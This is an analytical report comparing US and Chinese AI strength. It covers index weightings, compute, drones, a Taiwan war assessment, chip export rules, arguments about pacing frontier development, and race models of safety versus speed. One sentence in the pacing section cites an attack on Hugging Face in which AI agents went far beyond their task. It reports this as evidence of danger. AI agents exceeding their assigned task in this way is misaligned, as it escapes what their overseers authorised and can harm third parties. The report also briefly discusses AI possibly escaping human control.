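| Index | United States | China | Military measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 data | 70.78 | 36.41 | None |
| Stanford, 2024 data | 78.60 | 36.95 | None reported |
| Global AI Index, 2024 | 100 | about 54 | None in its main categories |
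| Chinese state institute, 2025 data | 78.44 | 60.49 | None in its five main groups |
| BCG, 2026 | Ahead, with no total | Behind | None |

The 2024 figures come from Outlook Business's *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. They are not comparable with the 2023 figures because Stanford cut the number of scored indicators from 42 to 23, according to AI Spectrum India. Another edition is due by the end of 2026, according to Stanford HAI.

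The fourth row is from the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, which compiles its index with Peking University. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, gives the American lead in this index as 19.96 points for 2024 and 17.95 for 2025. Stanford's index puts the lead for 2024 at 41.65 points, more than twice as large. The Chinese index includes international co-operation and the activity of open-source projects, which may help China, but the report does not give the weights.

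Rankings vary even more than scores. The Federal Reserve (2025) compared four indices, and China ranked second on Stanford's, 11th on the Global Innovation Index, 23rd on an index of governments' readiness for AI and 30th on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index. The IMF's index includes fixed telephone lines and the reliability of the post, so it is a poor guide to which countries could build a frontier model. VietnamPlus' *Top 10 nước dẫn đầu thế giới về năng lực cạnh tranh* (2026) reports that the Swiss business school IMD ranked China seventh in November 2026, using 88 criteria, 37 of them from a survey of executives.

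China can also come first, as it did in Fierce Network's *The top 25 global AI infra index is from FNTV* (2025). The index used OpenAI's Deep Research tool to calculate its scores, so it is weak evidence of a Chinese lead, even though its result looks as precise as the others.

### Four measures under three sets of weights

A composite of four measures already discussed shows how much the weights matter. As in BCG's method, the leader on each measure scores 100, and the other country's score is its value as a percentage of the leader's.

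| Measure | United States | China | US score | China's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack drones a month | 4,000 | 42,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Model lag | none | 7 months | 100 | 71 |
| Share of world AI compute | 72% | 10% | 100 | 14 |
| Agents running at once | 85 million | 12 million | 100 | 14 |

China's drone figure assumes that the reported order for a million drones was real and that the maker delivered them evenly over two years. The figure of 12 million agents is the midpoint of the range from 7 to 17 million. No particular lag naturally corresponds to a score of zero, so the scoring assumes that a country 24 months behind would get zero.

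| Weights | Drones | Lag | Compute | Agents | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 78 | 50 |
| Race to automate AI research | 0% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100 | 43 |
| Long land war | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 37 | 80 |

The leader changes when drones have about 43% of the weight, if the other three measures share the rest equally:

United States: 100 − 90w
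China: 33 + 67w
Equal when w = 67 / 157 ≈ 43%

The result can depend more on the data than on the weights. If the PLA received only a tenth of the drones in the reported order, the two countries' output would be nearly equal, and China would lead overall only if drones had more than 93% of the weight.

Equal weights are not neutral either, because compute share and the number of agents depend mostly on the same chips, which gives chips half the weight in the composite. Merging those two rows and weighting the resulting three equally gives 70 for the United States and 62 for China, cutting the American lead from 28 points to 8.

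### When adding gives the wrong answer

Adding measures together makes sense when more of one can make up for less of another. A compute total can add Nvidia and Google chips because either can run a model. But models depend on chips, and military software can depend on models, so an index that adds all three counts some of the chips' value three times.

Adding the scores also hides the lack of an essential component. If a country scores 100 for chips, 100 for models and zero for the software its soldiers use, its average is 67, although its army has no AI. Multiplying the scores would give zero, which describes that army more accurately. BCG uses multiplication to score data, for example, by multiplying the number of mobile subscriptions by their affordability.

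Sometimes one shortage caps everything else. Suppose that each country has 100,000 intelligence staff and that one person can check the work of ten AI agents (both numbers are invented):

Agents whose work staff can check: 100,000 × 10 = 1 million
Agents the chips can run: 85 million in the United States, 12 million in China
Agents in useful service: 1 million each

The United States' seven-to-one lead in capacity would give it no advantage here until the staff could check more work or the agents needed less checking.

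Always using each country's lowest score would not solve the problem. In the four-measure example, China would lead because its lowest score is 14, in compute, while the lowest US score is 10, in drones. But a shortage of small drones does not stop a country from running AI models. The right formula depends on how the measures work together for a particular purpose, which a general index of AI power does not have.

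### The measures in one table

A table avoids these problems because it doesn't add the measures together. JPMorganChase's scorecard, for example, shows which country is ahead in each of seven areas, including the military, and which way the balance is moving. The bank also maps how the areas depend on each other. It concludes that the United States has a meaningful but fragile overall lead. This is its analysts' judgement, and they give no formula that a reader could check.

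In the table below, high confidence means that plausible errors in the data would not change which country leads. Moderate confidence means that one wrong assumption could change it, and low confidence means that one country's figures are largely missing.

| Measure | United States | China | Who leads | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute supplied, 2022 to June 2026 | 72% of the world total | Under 10% | United States | High |
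| Agents running at once, end of 2025 | About 85 million | 7 to 17 million | United States | High |
| Best models, 2026 | In front | Six to eight months behind | United States | High |
| Models' hacking skill, mid-2026 | In front | Roughly four to seven months behind | United States | High |
| Infrastructure spending by the largest technology companies, 2026 | About $764 billion | About $102 billion | United States | High |
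| Small attack drones | About 4,000 a month delivered to one programme | One large unconfirmed order, very large civilian industry | China | Moderate for factories, low for the PLA's stock |
| Military AI in service | Maven and GenAI.mil in wide use | Thousands of requests, few confirmed systems | United States, on public evidence | Low |
| Adoption of AI by working-age people, 2025 | 26%, or 58 million | 15%, or 150 million | Depends on the measure | Low |

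The spending figures are Goldman Sachs projections reported in *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). Much of this money will buy chips, so the spending row is more a forecast of the compute row than a separate advantage. The trend in compute already favours the United States. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter citing Epoch AI, puts the American share of newly supplied compute at 60 to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

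The United States leads in six of the eight rows, but these are not six separate advantages, because the first five rows all depend heavily on American companies' chips and the money that buys them. In the rows closest to use by soldiers and workers, the United States either does not clearly lead or leads only on thin evidence.

### Whether allies count

The table covers only the United States and China, although each depends on other countries. Including allies would make little difference to the comparison of chips already installed. The rest of the world has about 18% of AI compute, and counting all of it as American would raise the US-to-China ratio only from about 7:1 to 9:1.

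The American lead in compute depends on allies, and without them it would gradually disappear as existing chips aged. Almost all AI computing power comes from chips made by one foundry company in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index. South Korea controls about 80% of the supply of high-bandwidth memory, BCG reports, and about half of the general-purpose processing capacity at the largest cloud companies uses chip designs from the British company Arm.

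Composite indices tend to miss this kind of power. In loveMONEY's *The world's AI superpowers, ranked*, whose categories match those of the Global AI Index, Taiwan scores 16 and ties with Denmark for 21st place. A ranking of national totals cannot show that other countries' totals depend on Taiwan.

Counting allies' output could change which country leads in drones. Ukraine's claimed output of 10 million a year is about 200 times the rate at which the Pentagon's main programme received drones in the summer of 2026. But Ukraine needs its drones for its own war, and many contain Chinese parts. An analyst should therefore count only what an ally could and would deliver in the conflict being assessed. The same rule should apply to China, so the chips it rents in Malaysia should not be counted when assessing a war.

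Allies cannot be sure of access to American models either. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released a version of Claude Mythos with safeguards, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. BCG reports that Anthropic had to suspend the model for every customer. Analysts who count Japan's or Britain's forces as users of American AI should check whether those forces would keep their access in a crisis.

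### A short net assessment of a war over Taiwan

Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015, judged weapons partly by how they made a rival respond. He thought that American bombers were valuable partly because they pushed the Soviet Union to spend heavily on air defences along its very long border. The method has roughly five steps:

1. State who is fighting, where, when and for what.
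2. Work out what each side must do at each stage.
3. Choose the measures that affect those tasks, and consider how the opponent would respond.
4. Judge who is ahead on each, and how sure that judgement is.
5. Name the assumptions that would reverse the result.

Suppose that China tries to land an army on Taiwan in 2027, that American forces fight from the first days using bases in Japan, and that nobody uses nuclear weapons. China has to get its troops across the strait and keep them supplied, while the United States, Japan and Taiwan try to sink enough ships to prevent that.

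| Period | Measure that matters | Who leads | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | Military AI in service | United States | Low |
| First month | Models' hacking skill | United States | Moderate |
| First month | Drones already within range | China | Low |
| First year | Monthly drone output | China | Moderate |
| First year | Agents running at once | United States | High |
| First year | Model lag | United States | Moderate |
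| Later | Capacity to make AI chips | Unclear | Low |
| Later | Adoption of AI in industry | Unclear | Low |

In the first month, the Americans have to find ships in a narrow strait, while the PLA has to find American ships across a large part of the western Pacific. Equally good recognition software would therefore probably help the PLA more. This may be why so many of the PLA's procurement requests for AI are for maritime surveillance.

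The American lead in hacking models also helps less at this stage, because hackers have to gain access to networks in advance. American agencies said in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. Small drones have too short a range to matter much until troops are ashore.

None of these leads looks large enough to decide a Chinese landing on Taiwan. In a war game that CSIS published in January 2023, the invasion failed in most of the 24 runs, though both sides suffered heavy losses. That result required Taiwan to keep fighting and American forces to join quickly, have access to their bases in Japan, and have enough long-range missiles to hit the Chinese fleet. An analyst predicting the first month of a war should look at these conditions before any of the AI measures.

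The ability to replace losses would matter more in a war that lasted a year. China could probably supply far more small drones, and American makers would lose any Chinese parts they still used. The United States could run roughly five to twelve times as many AI agents as China to search images, write software and look for weaknesses in enemy networks. Its lead in models might also grow, because China would lose much of its rented compute and its access to American models. Drone output would probably matter more than these advantages if Chinese troops were already fighting on Taiwan, but American advantages in intelligence and hacking would probably matter more in a blockade.

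After the first year, much would depend on whether Taiwan's chip factories survived. If they did not, American compute might almost stop growing while Huawei kept producing in China. This is the least certain part of the assessment, because it is unclear how quickly new factories in the United States, Japan and South Korea could replace the lost production.

Overall, the United States appears to have more AI than China but no clear advantage from it in the first month of a war. In a longer war, the advantage would depend on the kind of fighting. Reliable evidence that PLA units had good software for finding ships would shift the judgement about the first month towards China. If Japan refused to allow the use of its bases, the judgement would shift even more, because fewer American aircraft could reach the ships that American software had found.

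## How the choice of measure affects the pressure to race

Officials usually cite one figure when they explain a decision, and a government that trusts that figure above the others will favour policies that improve it. The table pairs each measure with a policy it encourages, a recent decision and a number that people have used to support that decision.

| Measure | Policy it favours | Decision | Figure cited |
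|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Export controls | US rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, November 2026 | Four Southeast Asian countries among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips |
| American share of China's chip market | Selling chips to China | Permission to sell the H200, December 2025 | Huawei able to make "a few million" chips in 2026 |
| Model lag | Faster development, curbs on distillation | Trump's refusal to slow AI down, September 2026 | A lead of six to nine months |
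| Drone output | Factories | Drone Dominance Program, December 2025 | About 4 million drones a year each in Ukraine and Russia |
| Adoption | Spreading AI through industry and government | China's "AI Plus" plan, August 2025 | 70% uptake by 2027, a target |

For drones, the policy follows easily from the number, because a government that wants to match another country's output needs factories. A month before the Pentagon announced its drone programme, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll gave production figures for Ukraine and Russia and said that China could probably make more than twice as many.

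Model lag is a less decisive guide. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and that every month therefore counted. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump refused to slow down for a similar reason. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked in July for tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation. ChinaTalk, however, argues that a lead of about seven months leaves the United States room to slow down. All of them accept roughly the same lead, so they must disagree about something else.

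### Chip exports judged by different measures

The H20, the chip Nvidia designed for China, shows how a change of measure can accompany a change of policy. It is weak in arithmetic but has more memory bandwidth than an H100. Earlier export limits had concerned arithmetic, but in April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered any chip with the H20's memory bandwidth or its speed of exchanging data with other chips. In July the government said it would grant licences after all, though the chip had not changed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

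Trade talks also played a part, since officials linked the July decision to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. That autumn, talks with China also led Washington to suspend for a year the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025). Analysts therefore cannot always infer which measure a government trusts from its export decisions, because those decisions sometimes reflect bargaining over something else.

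In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the government. The Commerce Department's conditions, published in January, capped Chinese sales of the chip at half of its American sales. Whether this was a large concession depends on the measure:

H200 compared with H20, by arithmetic: 1,980 / 296 ≈ 6.7 times
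H200 compared with H20, by memory bandwidth: 4.8 / 4.0 = 1.2 times

Bloomberg reported that officials thought the H200 sales carried little risk because Huawei could make a few million of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Epoch AI later estimated 430,000 for that chip and 1.5 million for all of Huawei's AI chips. If Epoch is right, the officials greatly overestimated the supply that the H200 would compete with.

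The argument for selling also relies on market share. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the House committee on China that Chinese-designed chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia held 90% or more before 2023. He concludes that export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long term. But a rising Chinese share does not show that China has enough chips, because controls also reduce the supply from abroad. Chan himself wants to keep the controls and put more effort into other policies.

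The rule of November 2026 reflects a switch from counting chips by location to counting them by access. Earlier American controls mainly concerned where a chip went and who bought it. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, dropped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS then described training models for Chinese companies abroad as a warning sign of military-intelligence use or work on weapons of mass destruction, but did not ban it. Chinese companies could apparently rent chips in Malaysia that they could not buy, which, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), helped to put Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers.

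The new rule requires a licence when a data centre anywhere will give a company based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number:

One H100: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP
Threshold: 12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

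The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure of 750. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies rented about 1,026,000 H100e abroad. To keep all of that without licences, they would have to spread it over some 1,350 unconnected data centres. Data centres that already serve them above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so the deadline falls in mid-February 2027. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

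If the rule works, China's share of world compute by access could fall from 14% to about 9%, but its share by location would not change. The threshold uses TPP, which ignores memory bandwidth, so it has the same weakness as the limits that the H20 stayed below. For the same TPP, H20s supply about eight times as much bandwidth as H100s. The rule may also be challenged in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was outside its rules, and had supported a bill in Congress to give it the power to regulate this.

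### Amodei's limit on slowing down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, uses the model lag as a budget. His argument for how far democracies can slow AI development goes roughly like this:

1. Developers are improving AI faster than they can make it safe, so extra time would reduce the danger.
2. Chinese labs would keep going at full speed if American labs slowed down.
3. It would be very dangerous for the Chinese government to have the most powerful AI.
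4. American labs should therefore not slow down so much that Chinese labs pull ahead.
5. The American lead sets the size of the permitted slowdown, so the United States should make the lead as large as it can.

He supports the first premise partly with the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went far beyond their task. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. This is a judgement about how quickly safety research would produce results, and people who build these systems disagree about it.

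Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities the lead covers, how a small advantage in models would produce military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances are left out of the comparison. He also sees a contradiction, because if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh those factors, and may escape human control, a lead does not guarantee that the leader will control it.

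Bauschard's questions affect the size of the budget. If a Chinese lead of two months would do little harm, American labs could slow down by slightly more than their own lead. The strict limit in step 4 holds only if falling behind at all would be disastrous.

### The slowdown allowed by leads of 4, 7 and 13 months

Suppose that American labs run at a fraction *s* of their normal speed for *t* months and that Chinese labs keep their present speed:

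Progress given up, in months = (1 − s) × t
Condition: (1 − s) × t ≤ lead

At half speed a lab gives up half a month of progress each month, so a given lead lasts twice as long as it would during a complete stop. The last column assumes that the government insists on a three-month lead at the end.

| Lead | Where the figure comes from | Complete stop | Half speed | Half speed, keeping three months |
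|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Epoch AI's average for open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| 7 months | Epoch AI's average for Chinese models, 2023–25 | 7 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 13 months | IFP's estimate from compute, if distillation stopped | 13 months | 26 months | 20 months |

The first two leads both come from Epoch and use the same index. A minister who read one page of its website would think there was time for two months at half speed, and one who read another would think there was time for eight. The 13-month lead does not exist yet, because it assumes that Chinese labs can no longer train on the outputs of American models.

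Only that last lead covers even the shorter end of Amodei's "year or two". Anthropic hopes to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months through export controls and curbs on distillation, which is exactly the amount he now proposes to use up. Anthropic therefore needs the larger lead for its safety argument and benefits commercially from the policies that would create it. This does not make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to use another source's estimate of the lead.

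In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted news article, reports that he called the delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is more than a third of a four-month lead, about a fifth of a seven-month lead and about a ninth of a 13-month lead.

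He also wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help to build its successor. Anthropic already waits 14 days. If each wait delayed the next generation by its full length, a four-month lead would cover the waits for one or two generations, a seven-month lead two or three, and a 13-month lead four to six. The actual delay would be shorter, since researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

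### When the follower slows down too

ChinaTalk disputes the table's assumption that Chinese labs would not slow down. It compares them to a cyclist who meets less wind by riding close behind another. Chinese labs distill American models, can adopt methods that others have already tested, and can buy training data and practice tasks more cheaply a few months after American labs have paid full price. With fewer new American models to follow, they would probably progress more slowly.

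IFP puts the Chinese lag at 13 months without distillation and about half that with it, which allows a rough calculation. If American labs stopped completely, Chinese labs might copy their way up to the American level in about seven months. They would then have nothing better to copy, so to go further they would need to be able to reach that level by themselves, which would take about 13 months at their normal speed. Amodei worries about Chinese projects pulling ahead, so 13 months may be the right estimate of how long American labs could stop, even though the measured lead is seven. With a compute advantage of 9 to 1 instead of IFP's 16 to 1, the 13-month figure drops to about 10.

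The blogger Zvi makes a similar distinction in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the fear is that China would then push the frontier much further.

The method of slowing down matters as well. A law might limit compute instead of time, and capability grows only with the logarithm of compute. Using the growth rate implied by IFP's figures, about thirteenfold a year in effective compute:

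Loss from halving compute = 12 × log(2) / log(13) ≈ 3.2 months
Cut that uses up a lead of L months = 1 − 1 / 13^(L/12)
For leads of 4, 7 and 13 months: 57%, 78% and 94%

American labs could therefore give up more than half their compute and still be level with China if the lead is only four months. This estimate is optimistic because labs also use compute to find better algorithms, so a lasting cut would slow their progress every year, in addition to the initial setback of a few months.

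ChinaTalk thinks that holding finished models back for longer would reduce the lead even less. If American labs kept each model private for another six months, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. The published lag might then shrink even if the true lag did not, because evaluators usually date a model from its release. A government that relied on the published lag would think its policy was failing. ChinaTalk already adds about two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate to account for models that American labs have not released.

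### How large a lead is enough

Qian argued in December that the debate lacks a figure for the lead at which slowing down becomes acceptable. Amodei wants the lead to be as large as possible, and the policies Qian examined imply the same goal. No lead can satisfy that goal, so a government pursuing it always has a reason to seek a larger one. If the government instead said that it would slow down once the lead reached 12 months, evaluators could tell it when that had happened.

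She also thinks that people change the subject when the American lead in models looks comfortable. They turn to what she calls the "but China" bundle, six claims about Chinese strength in talent, electricity, data, commercialisation, the use of open-weight models and diffusion. They cite these as proof that China is about to catch up, or as areas where China is so strong that the United States cannot risk its lead in models. In her view, those who make these claims often mistake an ambition for an achievement, or one example for the whole industry, and the claims are popular more because people fear losing than because the evidence supports them.

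On talent, Qian cites research showing that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American ones in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and she estimates that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. The pay gap depends on whom one compares, since Epoch AI found only a twofold difference for junior researchers at DeepSeek after adjusting for prices.

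A bigger problem with the retention figure is that it covers only people who had already moved to the United States, so it omits graduates who never leave China. 80,000 Hours says that more than half of the world's top AI researchers did their first degree in China and that more of them are staying there to work. If that continues, talent could matter to a slowdown lasting several years, even if hardly anyone moves back.

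Chips are a better test, because more of them would speed up Chinese labs directly. Chan reports that Chinese chipmakers aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. Suppose that they manage it and Huawei's output grows in proportion:

Huawei's expected compute for 2026 × 5: 0.88 million × 5 = 4.4 million H100e
Share of Nvidia's expected 2026 output: 4.4 / 23 ≈ 19%

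Even then, Huawei would make less than a fifth of what Nvidia expects to sell in 2026, and Nvidia's output would have grown in the meantime. The supply of high-bandwidth memory would also limit Huawei, however many processors it made. So Qian seems right that China's electricity would not change the frontier during a slowdown of up to about two years. For a longer slowdown, she would need to show that the chip shortage will last.

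Chan says that Chinese policymakers are racing in efficient models, adoption, robots and chips at once, and are not aiming mainly at the human-level AI that American labs want to build. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, and the Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Anthropic concedes that faster adoption could make up for weaker models, and Ding's diffusion argument is that adoption matters most.

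If they are right, these advantages matter a great deal to the long-term balance between the two countries. But they are a poor reason to refuse a slowdown in frontier development. Companies adopt models that already exist, and a six-month delay to the next model would hardly affect a factory that has not yet installed the current one. Fist and colleagues define pacing as shifting compute and staff, once automated AI research passes a danger threshold, to either safety work or running and applying existing models. An official who worries most about Chinese adoption should find the option of running and applying existing models attractive.

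The objection is stronger for hacking, because a few months' lead in finding software flaws is immediately useful. A government that thinks its rival has better factories may also see its lead in models as the only thing that offsets them. Qian treats the anxiety as largely psychological, but some of it comes from a real disagreement about which outcome to protect.

### What Chinese officials and laboratories count

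Chinese officials favour measures on which China is large or improving. These include official totals of exaflops and daily tokens, targets for AI uptake, and the state innovation index, on which the American lead is shrinking. They see all of these as support for spreading AI through the economy and replacing foreign chips. According to Chan, the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls, with semiconductors as a priority.

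Beijing's response to the H20 fits this. After Washington agreed to license the chip, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about its security and discouraged companies from buying it. Both governments were watching American chips' share of the Chinese market. Lutnick wanted that share to be high so that Chinese developers would depend on American chips, while Beijing wanted to reduce it to end that dependence.

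People who run Chinese laboratories judge by advanced chips and are more pessimistic. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, said that the gap with the United States might be widening. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. Anthropic notes that top Chinese labs name chip shortages as a main constraint, while officials and state media call export controls futile. Both sides have motives for their claims, since labs want their government's help in getting chips and officials want Washington to think that the controls have failed.

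Neither group has treated an American slowdown as a reason to slow down too. The Chinese government called Amodei's essay "fearmongering", The Straits Times reports. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This reading has some basis, because Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time, and the second request involves denying China chips.

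The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* examines this tension using a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has four inputs: the gap between the countries, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and doubt about whether the prize exists. Depending on these inputs, both countries pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other will not, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints. The newspaper thinks Amodei's essay assumes the last case. In the model, that case ends if the follower comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its chip supply is cut. Yet by the newspaper's count, the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

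This simple model leaves out how chip controls change the time available, so it cannot prove that they are useless. But it suggests that a government planning a slowdown needs to know how dangerous Chinese decision-makers think AI is, as well as how far behind China is. There is little public evidence of how dangerous they think it is. China has said it worries that Claude Mythos Preview could be used against it, which is a fear of American power more than of losing control of AI. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. But labs might test without publishing, and the September summit between Trump and Xi produced an agreement to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits.

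## Deciding what to publish about the gap

Publishing a figure for the gap may change how both countries behave. If the gap is small, the leader could cut safety work out of fear, and the follower could be encouraged to speed up. If it is large, the leader could relax. If nobody publishes a figure, each side may assume the worst. Researchers have modeled this problem, and the Cold War is a real example, but there is little direct evidence from AI.

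### What models of a race find

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and precautions slow it down:

Score = capability − safety

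The team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − enmity, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses its safety level once, picking the one that serves it best given what the others do.

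If the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the second team:

Leader's safety = gap ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.25, the leader takes a quarter of full precautions and runs a 75% risk of disaster. The formulas give these average risks for two teams:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
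|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, enmity = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, enmity = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, it is always safest for teams not to know even their own capability, but a lab that tests its models can hardly avoid learning it. The practical choice is between the last two columns, and either can be safer. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, so a disaster usually requires two weak teams. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut corners if their capabilities are close.

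Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of these assumptions for a race between two states but add luck. The stronger state usually wins, and a number *m*, which they call decisiveness, sets how reliably. In their main illustration, capability runs from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. A lead in score of a tenth of that range gives these chances of winning:

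m = 1: 54%
m = 6: 70%
m = 20: 95%

Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. At high m, a small lead nearly guarantees victory, so two states that learn they are close give up safety to get in front. At low m, luck matters more and cutting corners gains little, so publication mainly stops states that are far behind from taking risks to catch up.

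The paper suggests judging how decisive a real race is by how sure the participants are about progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident that a bomb would work, and American spending rose sharply while caution declined. In 2023 the paper warned that hype about language models could create needless danger. Lab leaders who expect superintelligence within a few years, or a lead that grows by itself, will behave as if the race were decisive, even if they are wrong. The model gives most reason to worry about publishing a narrow gap when leaders hold such beliefs.

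Neither model lets a team respond to what its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, they can hold back without any government forcing them to, and in between either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its latest capabilities, because it can build up a lead before its rival responds. Suppose that safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, both firms have agreed to keep pace with it, and one secretly races:

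Lead after two hidden months: (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1 month
Lead after six hidden months: (1 − 0.5) × 6 = 3 months

The model describes companies that maximise profit, though its authors think it might also apply to the United States and China. The model suggests that current information about AI models inside the labs matters most when the two sides are trying to restrain each other. A lag estimated only from released models is published too late to help with this.

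### A leader with six months of safety work to do

Publishing the size of the gap can make the leading country either more or less likely to do safety work. Suppose that the work would delay the leader by six months, and that its true lead is equally likely to be three months or nine. The leader values the work at 1 and would lose an amount *L* if the follower overtook it.

If an evaluator publishes the true gap, the leader does the work when the gap is nine months and skips it when the gap is three. If the gap stays secret, the leader has to make one choice for both cases:

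Value of doing the work under secrecy = 1 − L/2

| Cost of being overtaken | Choice under secrecy | Choice after publication |
|---|---|---|
| L = 1.5 | Does the work in both cases, and falls behind in one | Does it only if the gap is nine months |
| L = 3 | Skips the work in both cases | Does it only if the gap is nine months |

Publication therefore halves the chance of safety work if the leader is only moderately afraid of being overtaken, and raises it from zero to a half if the leader is very afraid. In both rows, the leader gains from knowing the gap. But if unsafe AI would also harm other countries, they would prefer secrecy in the first row.

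The example leaves out the follower, which can read the same report. A Chinese lab that reads of a three-month gap learns that skipping six months of its own precautions would put it in front. The leader expects this, so it has even less reason to wait.

Real estimates are also uncertain. If being overtaken would be L times as bad as the safety work is good, the leader should do the work only if the probability that the gap is three months is below 1/L. If L is 10, which is roughly in the spirit of Amodei's argument about China, the leader must be more than 90% sure that its lead is nine months. A published range of "three to nine months" would leave the leader as unsure as it was when the gap was secret.

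### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles earlier and in larger numbers than the United States. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, traces this mistaken belief to Soviet secrecy, thin intelligence, biased analysis, deceptive Soviet announcements and the real tests. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet missiles as early as 1959. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

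The analysis behind the alarm compared the missiles the United States then planned to build with a forecast of what the Soviet Union would build, so it counted no existing missiles on either side. Counting missiles was also a problem. According to the CIA's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975), two estimates of late 1959 were the first to emphasize the number of launchers over the number of missiles, because launchers mattered more militarily.

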